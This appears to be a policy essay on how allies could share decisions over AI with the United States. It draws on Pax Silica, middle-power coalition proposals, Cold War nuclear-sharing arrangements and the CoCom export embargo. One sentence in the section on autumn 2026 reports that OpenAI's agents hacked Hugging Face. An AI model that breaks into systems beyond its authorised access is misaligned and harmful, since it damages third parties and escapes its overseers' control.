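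The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines two things the participants agree to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy supplies and digital platforms that AI supply chains depend on. The participants also resolve to set up working groups.

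Five groups have been proposed:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The declaration gives participants no vote or veto and imposes no binding duties. They reaffirm the importance of cooperating on enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own. They recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but none promises access to a model or a chip. They also did not settle on a common term for AI. The declaration uses the American phrase "super intelligence", and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

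Pax Silica therefore sits between the second and third steps of the ladder. Its meetings allow consultation, and it has made a start on common standards with the new definitions, which are still too broad to settle a licence application. To reach the third step, the participants would need to agree on a list of goods or a test for judging them.

The arrangement also fails the test in Ikenberry's theory. Under the San Francisco Declaration, Washington can still restrict a model or a chip without asking anyone, and an ally that lost access would have no procedure for objecting.

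Defenders of an informal arrangement can reply that it grows quickly and attracts many members. Pax Silica went from 7 signatories to 25 in about eight months, while a treaty with binding votes might have taken years to negotiate and ratify. Informality also lets governments with different laws and relations with China take part. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* reports that Erez Askal, who heads Israel's national AI directorate, defended the approach as "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their technological independence through alliances.

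This explains why Pax Silica has no treaty, but not why it has no decision rule. Abbott and Biersteker showed that states can make collective decisions in informal bodies. For example, Pax Silica's members could agree to give each other thirty days to object before adding a shared item to a control list.

Twenty-five governments would find it hard to accept a rule strict enough to stop leaks if one of them also belongs to China's organisation. A smaller group of chip-producing states might agree on more.

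Such rules are most likely to come from the working groups. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months. If the groups produce a common control list by May 2027, Pax Silica will have reached the third step. Giving allies a right to delay or block an American restriction would be a much larger change, and nothing on the published agenda suggests such a right.

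## The view that allies should pool decisions without the United States

When Anthropic suspended its two models in June 2026, allied governments had no procedure for objecting and no comparable model of their own. Those who want allies to act together without the United States expect this to happen again. They argue that dependence on American AI lets Washington pressure allies, and that no middle power is important enough to resist alone. But together, the middle powers have many leading AI researchers, large public treasuries and pension funds, and hundreds of millions of wealthy customers. They also make equipment that the American AI industry cannot easily replace.

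### Weaponized interdependence

The theory behind this view comes from "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article in *International Security* by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They pointed out that global networks are often lopsided. New users tend to connect where most others already are, so payments and internet traffic end up passing through a few hubs. Many scholars had instead expected trade to make countries depend on each other, so that none could hurt another without hurting itself.

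A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system in Belgium that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks.

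Both effects apply to AI. Ministries and companies in allied countries send confidential material to models that run on American computers, and the US government can order developers to stop serving foreigners. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) cite Farrell and Newman's article and warn that states with frontier AI could copy sensitive data, degrade a service or end it. They think refusing foreign AI would be no safer, because a country could then fall behind economically and militarily.

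The theory explains how the United States can apply pressure, but it does not show that a group of allies could escape that pressure. Allies that depend on the same hub still depend on it when they act together. Acting together helps them only if they can offer or withhold something the United States wants, or can afford an alternative that none could afford alone.

The June suspension also does not fully fit the theory. Farrell and Newman write about deliberate coercion, whereas Leicht thinks the US government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. An ally can answer a threat with a threat of its own, but it needs advance notice or a backup model to protect itself from a careless decision.

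Allies could bargain as a group over access and safety, share selected capabilities such as computing centres, or build a frontier model together. Advocates of joint action often treat these three programmes as one, though they require very different amounts of money and trust. ECFR's *Capability club*, for example, starts from the need for guaranteed access to frontier models, then proposes that a club of middle powers share the cost of developing them. Most proposals for joint action would have allies pool resources before they pool decisions.

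### Bargaining together over access and safety

Canada's prime minister made the best-known case for joint bargaining at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He argued that a middle power that negotiates alone with a hegemon does so "from weakness" and ends up competing with its peers to be the most accommodating. He proposed a different coalition for each issue. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons" and "hyper-scalers", the largest cloud companies.

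Carney did not explain how such a coalition would make decisions. Coalitions that change with each issue also have a weakness in bargaining, because one formed only for AI has no agreed way to respond if Washington links AI to trade or defence, as it did when it suspended its technology deal with Britain. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported a policy adviser's complaint, at a June meeting in Ottawa, that the speech had led to little.

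Britain's initiative is more cautious. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave in April as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) proposed that middle powers invest jointly in parts of the AI industry where they share an advantage and work together on resilience, including AI security. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) named France, Germany and Canada as partners. Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the work of AISI, which had just tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

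Carney would seek leverage by bringing countries together until they are too large to ignore, while Kendall hopes to gain it by making Britain an "indispensable partner". She insisted this should not weaken Britain's relationship with Washington. Under her plan, Britain would share testing methods and some investment but keep its decisions on regulation and access. By July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) was arguing that a British strategy based only on closeness to the United States looked less sensible "with every passing day".

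Governments became more active in September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and a former Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. On 18 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of ministers on AI safety. A British and Canadian statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), calls them "like-minded ministers", but Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Solomon spoke of G20 ministers. The difference matters because the G20 includes the United States and China.

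Four days later, Solomon and his G7 counterparts discussed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release. Carney had suggested basing it on the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. If the new board worked the same way, each government would decide for itself whether to follow its advice, so it would reach the third step of the ladder at most.

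At the United Nations on 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which twenty countries and the EU supported and Britain did not sign. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes it at length. The signatories want developers to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

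Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. Even if UN members created the institution, its meetings would only be consultations unless states also agreed on what the meetings could decide. Canada joined a further declaration in November, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

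The Call's supporters did not persuade Washington. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Many analysts think a standards body would achieve little without American and Chinese support, according to *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, reporter.gr's Greek account of a Wall Street Journal article.

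Some of the leaders involved seem to accept this, and to see the middle powers' role as preparing an agreement that the superpowers later join. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* reports that Australia's prime minister signed the Call but also wants the United States and China to agree to a global pact like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to unite G20 leaders around common AI standards at their Manchester summit in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese approval, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico article.

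Allies that bargained together would jointly decide what to ask for and what to offer in return. Each would still decide which models to buy, how to regulate them and whether to sign a separate deal. To keep Washington or a developer from drawing one member away with a separate offer, they would have to promise not to accept such offers while the group was negotiating. Neither Carney nor Kendall proposed such a promise.

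### Sharing selected capabilities

Brookings proposes a more substantial approach, which it calls "modular sovereignty". AI depends on several layers, including chips, computing centres, data, models and applications, and no middle power can supply them all. Allies would therefore build enough capacity in the most important layers that losing one supplier would not force them to give in politically, and accept dependence in the rest.

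The members would pool large training runs, some research on foundation models, computing centres, testing, energy investment and certain datasets. Governments and companies would still control applications and deployment, including models for their own languages and industries. A hospital system in Germany and a railway in Japan could adapt the same underlying model, and neither country would have a say in how the other used it.

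Unlike the diplomatic initiatives, this proposal includes a rule for making decisions. Countries and companies would get rights to the shared infrastructure and intellectual property according to what they contributed. A supermajority would approve major allocations, so no single member could block them, and technical experts would make the technical decisions. This would take allies to the fifth and sixth steps of the ladder, though only for the resources they had pooled. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies, provided they did not divert shared assets or weaken the group's security.

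Brookings proposes that allies concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, transport and other physical systems. American companies are less established there than in general-purpose AI, but China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024. Allies could not beat Chinese suppliers on price, so they would compete where buyers care who controls the system, such as in water supply or defence. A few governments and companies could begin with a joint project around Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and other machines.

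Governments would also promise to buy the results. Public authorities in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, far more than any government has offered for AI computing centres. Each government would commit a share of its purchases in categories such as telecommunications and robotics, and would let suppliers from the other members compete for that share. Governments may find this harder to accept than a vote on computing time, because a ministry would have to keep its promise even if an American company later offered a better product.

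The proposal would reduce dependence on the United States but not end it. Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still restrict its hardware. Brookings expects the United States might threaten to impose licence conditions on chips or use security ties to discourage members from taking part. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips, using software that can move between suppliers, and continuing to cooperate within Pax Silica where interests overlap.

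### Building a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers and policy specialists, want middle powers to go further and build frontier models in a multinational partnership. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published their blueprint in November 2025. They put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. They also cite an October 2025 count in which the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the other six G7 members together had 79,000.

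The partnership would not need to match total American computing power, because much of a country's computing power is used to run models for users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay based on the blueprint, compares training a model to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. The members would share the cost of training, and each would run the model as much as its own people needed. Much of the partnership's computing power would come from new European centres. The blueprint assumed that five of them would each have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027, but Brookings now reports that the first will probably not operate until about mid-2028.

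The figure on talent is more striking, with 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. The sample was the 100 most-cited people who list "machine learning" as a field on Google Scholar, and meeting either condition was enough to be counted. A Canadian at an American company therefore counts, as would an American at a French university. The figure counts how many researchers have some tie to another country, not how many would move. Citations also favour people with long publishing careers, who may not be the engineers a frontier laboratory needs most.

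Member governments would oversee the partnership and decide whether to license its models, run them centrally or release them openly. The blueprint would give the appointed managers wide autonomy, because slow consensus procedures have held back some earlier international projects. The founding members would choose the voting rule. Each country would decide how to use the finished models at home.

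Leicht's *The Moonshot* describes a similar project at a much higher price, $500 billion over four years. Leicht tries to price everything the project would need. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion, but those figures cover only one of each, and a developer may need several in a year.

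| What the money would pay for | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and secure data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Teams and technology from existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
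| Use of foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

He warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be quite inaccurate, though he thinks they are the right order of magnitude. He also thinks the low training costs reported for Chinese models are misleading, because they leave out experiments and the computing power that a developer's own coding agents use.

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation to join. Members would commit most of their contributions in advance and could not take them back if they left. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access but would not have full voting rights. A company with its own leadership would do the research, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it. So the governments would decide together to fund the project, then delegate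 most later decisions.

They would also need to coordinate some export decisions. The project would rely on American chips, and Leicht thinks Washington might stop their sale. In that case, members would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory chips. He calls this threat a "coercion shield". Every member would benefit, but the Dutch government would have to carry out the most important part and would probably face the strongest American retaliation. Brookings advises middle powers against using their supply-chain positions to apply pressure, because it thinks this would provoke a confrontation they should avoid.

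Leicht wrote the essay both for readers who might send it to their superiors as a plan and for readers who might take it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which shows that an idea will not work by spelling out what it would require. He doubts that governments would pay for the project, but he does not dismiss the reasoning behind it. He thinks a smaller version would be useless if frontier AI proves decisive and Washington stays unreliable.

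### Whether the group needs to reach the frontier

Critics object that a group of middle powers could not catch up with the leading American developers. The gap has widened since the blueprint appeared. The blueprint forecast that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and planned investment has since grown a great deal. Leicht adds that a new laboratory would start without its own advanced coding agents, which the leading developers use to speed up their research, and that those developers might refuse to sell it theirs.

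This objection is close to decisive against a joint frontier model, because even advocates such as Abecassis and colleagues concede that only models competitive with the frontier would make members less vulnerable. They say that a failed attempt would still bring researchers home and leave useful datasets and computing centres.

Countries can bargain without having a frontier model. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) accepts that middle powers will not break American and Chinese dominance, but argues that they could negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. Developers want governments and businesses to trust them, and would suffer if an AI-driven attack disrupted many countries at once. How much a bloc could obtain depends on its members. The Call's signatories include the Netherlands, home of ASML, but not Japan or South Korea, which supply other important parts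 of the chip industry.

Allies can also prepare for an interruption without trying to reach the frontier. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, compares computing capacity to the reserves a country keeps for essential needs, and says this has "nothing to do with the race for frontier AI". If American models went offline, a hospital could use a weaker one until they returned. An ally that can manage this way for a few months is also better able to refuse a bad offer.

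Leicht doubts that a model some months behind the frontier would help a country much. He argues that if Washington withholds the best models, a weaker one will not protect the country, and if Washington does not, the country would do better to import the best models. But access may be cut off only temporarily, as it was under the June controls, and a fallback is most useful then.

A fallback does not require much pooling, however. A government can keep a downloadable model on its own servers, and needs partners mainly to share the cost of computers and testing. Allies that want only a fallback have good reason to share that cost, but much less reason to let the others outvote them.

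## How the United States shared nuclear decisions with its allies

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of how the United States deals with its allies over a capability it could keep to itself. Since 1943 it has promised various allies a veto, consultation, technical secrets, missiles and seats on a planning committee. Many of the treaties and once-secret records are now public, so we can compare what each ally could decide with what it offered in return.

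### How Britain won and lost a veto

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did, but it lacked the money and the safe factory sites to finish alone. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to combine the two projects. Under the terms in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither government would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent. If the two disagreed, the bomb would stay unused, so Britain had a veto. Britain consented to its use against Japan in July 1945.

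A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian agreed the programme of work and allocated scarce materials. In return, Churchill let the American president set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war, and accepted that British access to information about large plants would depend on case-by-case arrangements. Britain could block the bomb's use even though it did not have all the information needed to make one.

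Few Americans knew of these promises. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. US State Department records show that after Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of that agreement, and the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy.

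In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor. The Act ended the wartime partnership, and Congress passed it without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive, 1946) barred Americans from exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that international safeguards worked. It also barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from giving nuclear material to foreign governments. Anyone who passed on secret data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

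President Truman had already begun to read the promises narrowly. In November 1945 he signed a memorandum with the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation". He later told Attlee that this covered only basic science, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, which they needed, but much less on the information that Britain needed.

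Uranium was Britain's main source of leverage. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, so Britain stockpiled more than it could use while the American programme ran short. By November 1947 the British stock was 3,250 tons, according to *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record by US Defense Secretary Forrestal. The State Department wanted most of that ore and an end to the British veto. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, whose support the Marshall Plan needed, said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the negotiators failed.

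In January 1948 the Americans persuaded Britain to give up its veto over the use of the bomb and, over time, its surplus ore. In return they agreed to exchange information in nine areas, though Arneson admitted that they shared less than Britain wanted. The Combined Policy Committee continued to allocate uranium. Britain therefore kept a say over uranium, which it could help supply, but lost its say over the bomb, where it had only a promise to rely on.

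Attlee tried to recover some of that say in December 1950, after Truman had given reporters the impression that he might use the bomb in the Korean War. Truman told him that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain, but refused to put this in writing when Attlee asked (Jessup, 1950, *Memorandum for the Record*). Even the spoken promise alarmed American officials. The next day they drafted a communiqué saying only that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed, and they later asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files.

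### How Britain regained access to American secrets

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The United States expanded its nuclear cooperation with Britain over the same years. Under a 1955 agreement, each side could share what it "deems necessary" for defence planning, training and judging enemy capabilities (UK Government, 1955). Britain gained access to weapon designs only under the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958.

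The 1958 text, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), opens by stating that both countries had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Congress had just amended the McMahon Act to let the president share design information with allies only if they had made such progress, and the US Code still contains this condition.

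Under the agreement, the two governments jointly determine what information they need to exchange for purposes such as defence planning and training, so either can refuse. For weapon design, the government that holds the information consults the other and then decides alone. Neither may pass the other's secrets to a third country without permission, and neither may transfer a complete weapon. In 1959 they amended the agreement so that Britain could buy weapon parts other than warheads, as the prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Anglo-American Agreement*).

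Britain gained a great deal of knowledge this way but no new say over American weapons. It is also hard to tell how much Britain's own hydrogen bomb contributed to the change, because the United States had other reasons to share. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had made it keener to combine its scientific work with that of its allies, and it wanted missile bases in Britain. The Conservative MP John Biggs-Davison told the Commons that many members had accepted the missiles only on the understanding that Congress would revise the McMahon Act (Hansard, 1958).

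Britain also needed a way to deliver its warheads. It had dropped its own long-range missile in 1960 and planned to arm its bombers with Skybolt, a missile the United States was developing. In December 1962, President Kennedy told Prime Minister Harold Macmillan at Nassau in the Bahamas that he had decided to cancel American production because of cost and delay, a decision in which Britain had no part. According to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy offered to finish developing Skybolt jointly and split the remaining cost equally, or to discuss an older missile called Hound Dog. Macmillan turned down both and asked for Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch.

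Kennedy agreed to supply Britain with Polaris missiles without warheads. Britain would build the submarines and the warheads and assign the force to NATO, except when its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. That exception has left Britain with the final decision on firing its weapons, although it relies on the United States for the missiles. The two governments signed the sales agreement in April 1963 and updated it for the Trident missile in 1982, according to Dreadnought Alliance's *60th Anniversary of the Polaris Sales Agreement* (2023).

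### Missiles with two keys

Britain gained a veto over the use of some American warheads by agreeing to host Thor missiles, which could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain supplied the sites, then owned and operated the missiles. The United States kept ownership and custody of the warheads. Launching the missiles was "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments".

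Twenty Royal Air Force squadrons received sixty Thor missiles, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*. An American detachment guarded the warheads and received Washington's orders to release them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The arrangement is called "dual key" because a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Either government could therefore prevent a nuclear strike with the missiles.

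The opposition in Parliament objected. George Brown pointed out that Britain would have much less control over Thor than over its own bombers, according to Hansard (1958), and another MP complained that Britain was supplying labour and money for purposes only the Americans could decide. Brown was right, since Britain could send its bombers on its own, but the other MP overlooked that launching Thor also required a British key.

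The key also gave Britain more control than it had over American bombers on its soil. The two governments had agreed that the use of those bases in an emergency was a matter for joint decision, but no British officer could physically stop an American crew. In June 1958 Macmillan and President Eisenhower approved the Murphy-Dean Agreement, which set out how they would consult before using American nuclear forces in Britain or British forces with American warheads. Jones (2024) argues in *A matter of joint decision* that the agreement revealed how limited Britain's nuclear "independence" was in the late 1950s.

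A dual key does not let the host country keep the weapon. Turkey had a similar arrangement for American Jupiter missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union, without consulting the Turkish government, that he would remove them. Britain lost its veto over the Thor missiles when the last of them left service in 1963. By then the United States had missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from its own territory and from submarines.

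### Why the Multilateral Force failed

Kennedy and Macmillan had also agreed at Nassau to work towards a multilateral NATO nuclear force. The United States then proposed a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with sailors from several countries on each ship. The participating countries would own the force together and share its cost, but the United States would keep a veto over firing. American officials hoped this would give West Germany a part in nuclear defence without it building its own bomb. Several allied navies sent sailors to serve together on an American destroyer as a trial.

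European governments had good reason to doubt the plan. They would be paying for missiles that the United States could stop them from using and did not need, since it already had far more than the force would carry. Giving up the American veto would have made the force more attractive in Europe, but it would also have increased fears of German access to nuclear weapons, and Congress was unlikely to agree to it.

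West Germany was the only strong supporter among the larger allies. France opposed the force, and Britain did not want to give up control of its own weapons. Harold Wilson's new Labour government proposed a different joint force in late 1964, and that December President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons that allowed a force that included West Germany. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids nuclear states to transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone.

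### What the Nuclear Planning Group decides

After failing to share ownership of the weapons, the allies created a committee to discuss them, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, in December 1966. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)* (2026), only seven countries sat on it at a time. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other allies took turns in the remaining three. Membership opened to every ally in 1979, though France has chosen to stay out.

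The Group's work and a decision to use nuclear weapons would proceed as follows:

1. Senior officials from allied capitals discuss policy, plans and the safety of the weapons in the High Level Group, which the United States chairs.
2. A staff group of national delegates prepares the ministers' meetings and gives political advice.
3. Defence ministers decide by consensus on matters such as common policy, the forces NATO needs and its exercises. Any member can block a decision.
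4. In a war, the Group would have to give political approval to a NATO nuclear mission under the procedure NATO has published.
5. The US president would still have to authorise the use of American weapons.
6. If an allied aircraft were to carry an American bomb, that ally's government would have to let it fly.

The third step has produced real decisions. The Group's early communiqués covered atomic demolition munitions (in effect, nuclear mines), the use of tactical weapons in defence and allies' part in planning (walberque, *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*). In June 2026 ministers agreed to continue modernising NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthening its planning (NATO, 2026). An official told reporters that Washington was "fully leaning in" to nuclear sharing (UK Defence Journal, *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*).

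The Group cannot order a president to use a nuclear weapon or stop a president from using American submarines or bombers outside a NATO mission. In 1962 the United States and Britain promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, but only if time and circumstances allowed, and a missile attack might leave no time.

NATO (2026) says on its nuclear policy page that the allies have "political control" of all aspects of NATO's nuclear decision-making, while the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its bombs in Europe. The allies' control covers NATO's common policy but not the weapons. NATO itself owns no nuclear weapons, as Chatham House's *NATO nuclear policy* (2021) points out.

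### France's choice

In September 1958, France's new leader, Charles de Gaulle, proposed that the United States, Britain and France jointly decide on global strategy, including the use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower refused. De Gaulle also doubted that an American president would risk the destruction of American cities to defend European ones, a doubt that no consultation procedure could remove.

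France tested its own bomb in 1960. Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on terms like Britain's, but de Gaulle refused in January 1963, partly because France did not yet have the submarines or suitable warheads. Britain's purchase also clashed with de Gaulle's aim of an independent deterrent in Europe, according to CVCE's *Communiqué of John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan on nuclear defence systems* (1962). In 1966 he withdrew France from NATO's integrated military command.

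Building its own nuclear weapons and missiles gave France sole control over them and spared it from depending on an American supplier for its missiles. But it took longer than buying Polaris and gave France no greater say over American weapons. France also didn't share its nuclear decisions with other European countries. French, Italian and West German ministers had agreed in 1957 and 1958 to cooperate on nuclear weapons, but de Gaulle ended the project soon after he took power.

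### Which explanation fits

An ally might gain a say because it has the capability itself, because Washington fears the ally will build its own weapons, or because Washington needs its territory. The table shows where each arrangement falls on the ladder of sharing and what the United States wanted at the time.

| Arrangement | Step on the ladder | What the United States wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Veto over use | British scientists and a faster bomb |
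| Truman and Attlee's communiqué, 1950 | Being informed | Allied support during the Korean War |
| Thor missiles, 1958 | Veto over these missiles only | Sites within range of the Soviet Union |
| Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 | Consultation on design secrets | British research and closer cooperation after Sputnik |
| Nassau, 1962 | None: Britain decides on its own weapons | British forces for NATO |
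| Multilateral Force, never built | Veto over use, including an American one | A German role without a German bomb |
| Nuclear Planning Group, 1966 | Veto over common policy, consultation on American weapons | Allied support for NATO strategy and no new nuclear powers |
| French force | None: France decides alone | No French force outside NATO's plans |

An ally's nuclear capability best explains whether it received American technical secrets, because American law made capability a condition, but it does not explain which allies gained a say over American weapons. Britain had a general veto over their use in 1943, when it had no bomb, and did not regain that veto after building one. Having its own weapons instead gave Britain a force it could use if it disagreed with Washington.

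American fear that allies would build their own nuclear weapons explains the Multilateral Force and much of the Nuclear Planning Group, where West Germany and Italy received permanent seats although neither had nuclear weapons. But this fear did not stop Congress from ending nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain then built its own bomb. The fear seems to have mattered most for West Germany, whose rearmament worried its neighbours and the Soviet Union. It led the United States to consult West Germany, but not to give it control of a weapon.

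The explanation that the United States shared vetoes because it needed allies' territory fits the vetoes after 1948 best. Britain gained a key to the Thor missiles, which the United States had to place within range of the Soviet Union, and lost it when the missiles left. Unlike Pax Silica, the Thor rule could stop the United States from doing something it wanted to do. The Quebec Agreement fits less well, because the United States did not need British bases for the bomb. But according to Forrestal, an American official attributed the agreement's consent clause partly to Britain's fear of reprisals if the United States used the bomb in Europe.

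### How far the comparison applies to AI

If AI followed this pattern, allies would be most likely to gain a veto over particular facilities or supplies that the United States needed from them. A government that hosts an American data centre might demand the right to approve some military uses of it. But a developer can copy its model to a data centre in another country within hours, so the host's refusal would stop very little. The United States could not have moved a Thor site out of Britain and still reached its targets with the same missile.

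Custody of a model is also harder to share because its weights can be copied. American guards at a British base could count the warheads to check that none was missing, but someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place. Washington therefore has reason to keep the weights in the United States and let allies use the model over the internet. That leaves an ally more exposed to being cut off than Britain was with Polaris, because the developer can end access at once, while Britain had the missiles aboard its own submarines.

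AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. The McMahon Act put nuclear material and weapons under government ownership and revoked patents useful only for making them, so a president could bargain with government property. Private companies own the leading AI models, and the US government has clearer legal powers to stop them from serving an ally than to make them serve one. A president can therefore threaten to withdraw access more easily than guarantee it. Allies can also deal directly with the AI companies, which they could not do with the makers of the bomb.

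Allies would find it difficult to repeat Britain's route back to American secrets with AI. Britain had to make "substantial progress" towards nuclear weapons of its own, and no ally has a developer at the frontier of AI. West Germany's route also looks difficult to repeat. Its neighbours believed it could build a bomb within a few years, but the allies are unlikely to build a frontier model soon, and such a model would worry Washington less than a German bomb did.

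A president personally decides whether to use a nuclear weapon and rarely has to, while people use AI models millions of times a day. A body like the Nuclear Planning Group could therefore at most agree on general rules for AI, such as which tests a model must pass before armed forces rely on it.

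## How allies ran a joint veto on exports to the Soviet bloc

The United States shared vetoes over its nuclear weapons mainly when it needed an ally's territory. It also needed its allies' help to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union, so Western governments ran a joint embargo from 1950 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Any member could block another member's sale of an embargoed product to a communist country. CoCom is the closest precedent for a shared decision on exports of AI chips or models.

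### Members, lists and reviews

CoCom began work in January 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing membership to the seventeen countries the Heritage Foundation lists. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality, though both cooperated informally.

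The members signed no treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, doubted that they had ever written their agreement down. They had promised one another to follow rules adopted unanimously, but had no legal duty to obey a decision, and the committee could not punish anyone. German officials told OTA that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because the French would not acknowledge it publicly and national parliaments would have to debate the embargo. Secrecy made membership possible, but it also kept voters from judging how their governments used the veto.

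The committee kept three lists:

- The munitions list covered all military items.
- The atomic energy list covered nuclear materials, reactors and their components.
- The industrial list covered civilian goods with military uses, such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment.

Governments argued mostly about the industrial list and seldom about weapons or nuclear materials. Members embargoed the most sensitive goods on that list, limited the quantity of others, and allowed sales of the rest if the exporting government monitored their use and reported the sale.

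The members reviewed the lists every few years. For the 1979 review, governments submitted proposals at least four months ahead, and others could respond with counterproposals. The members then negotiated in two rounds, and the changes they agreed on took effect after 60 days. By one estimate in the OTA study, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had fallen to 149 by 1976.

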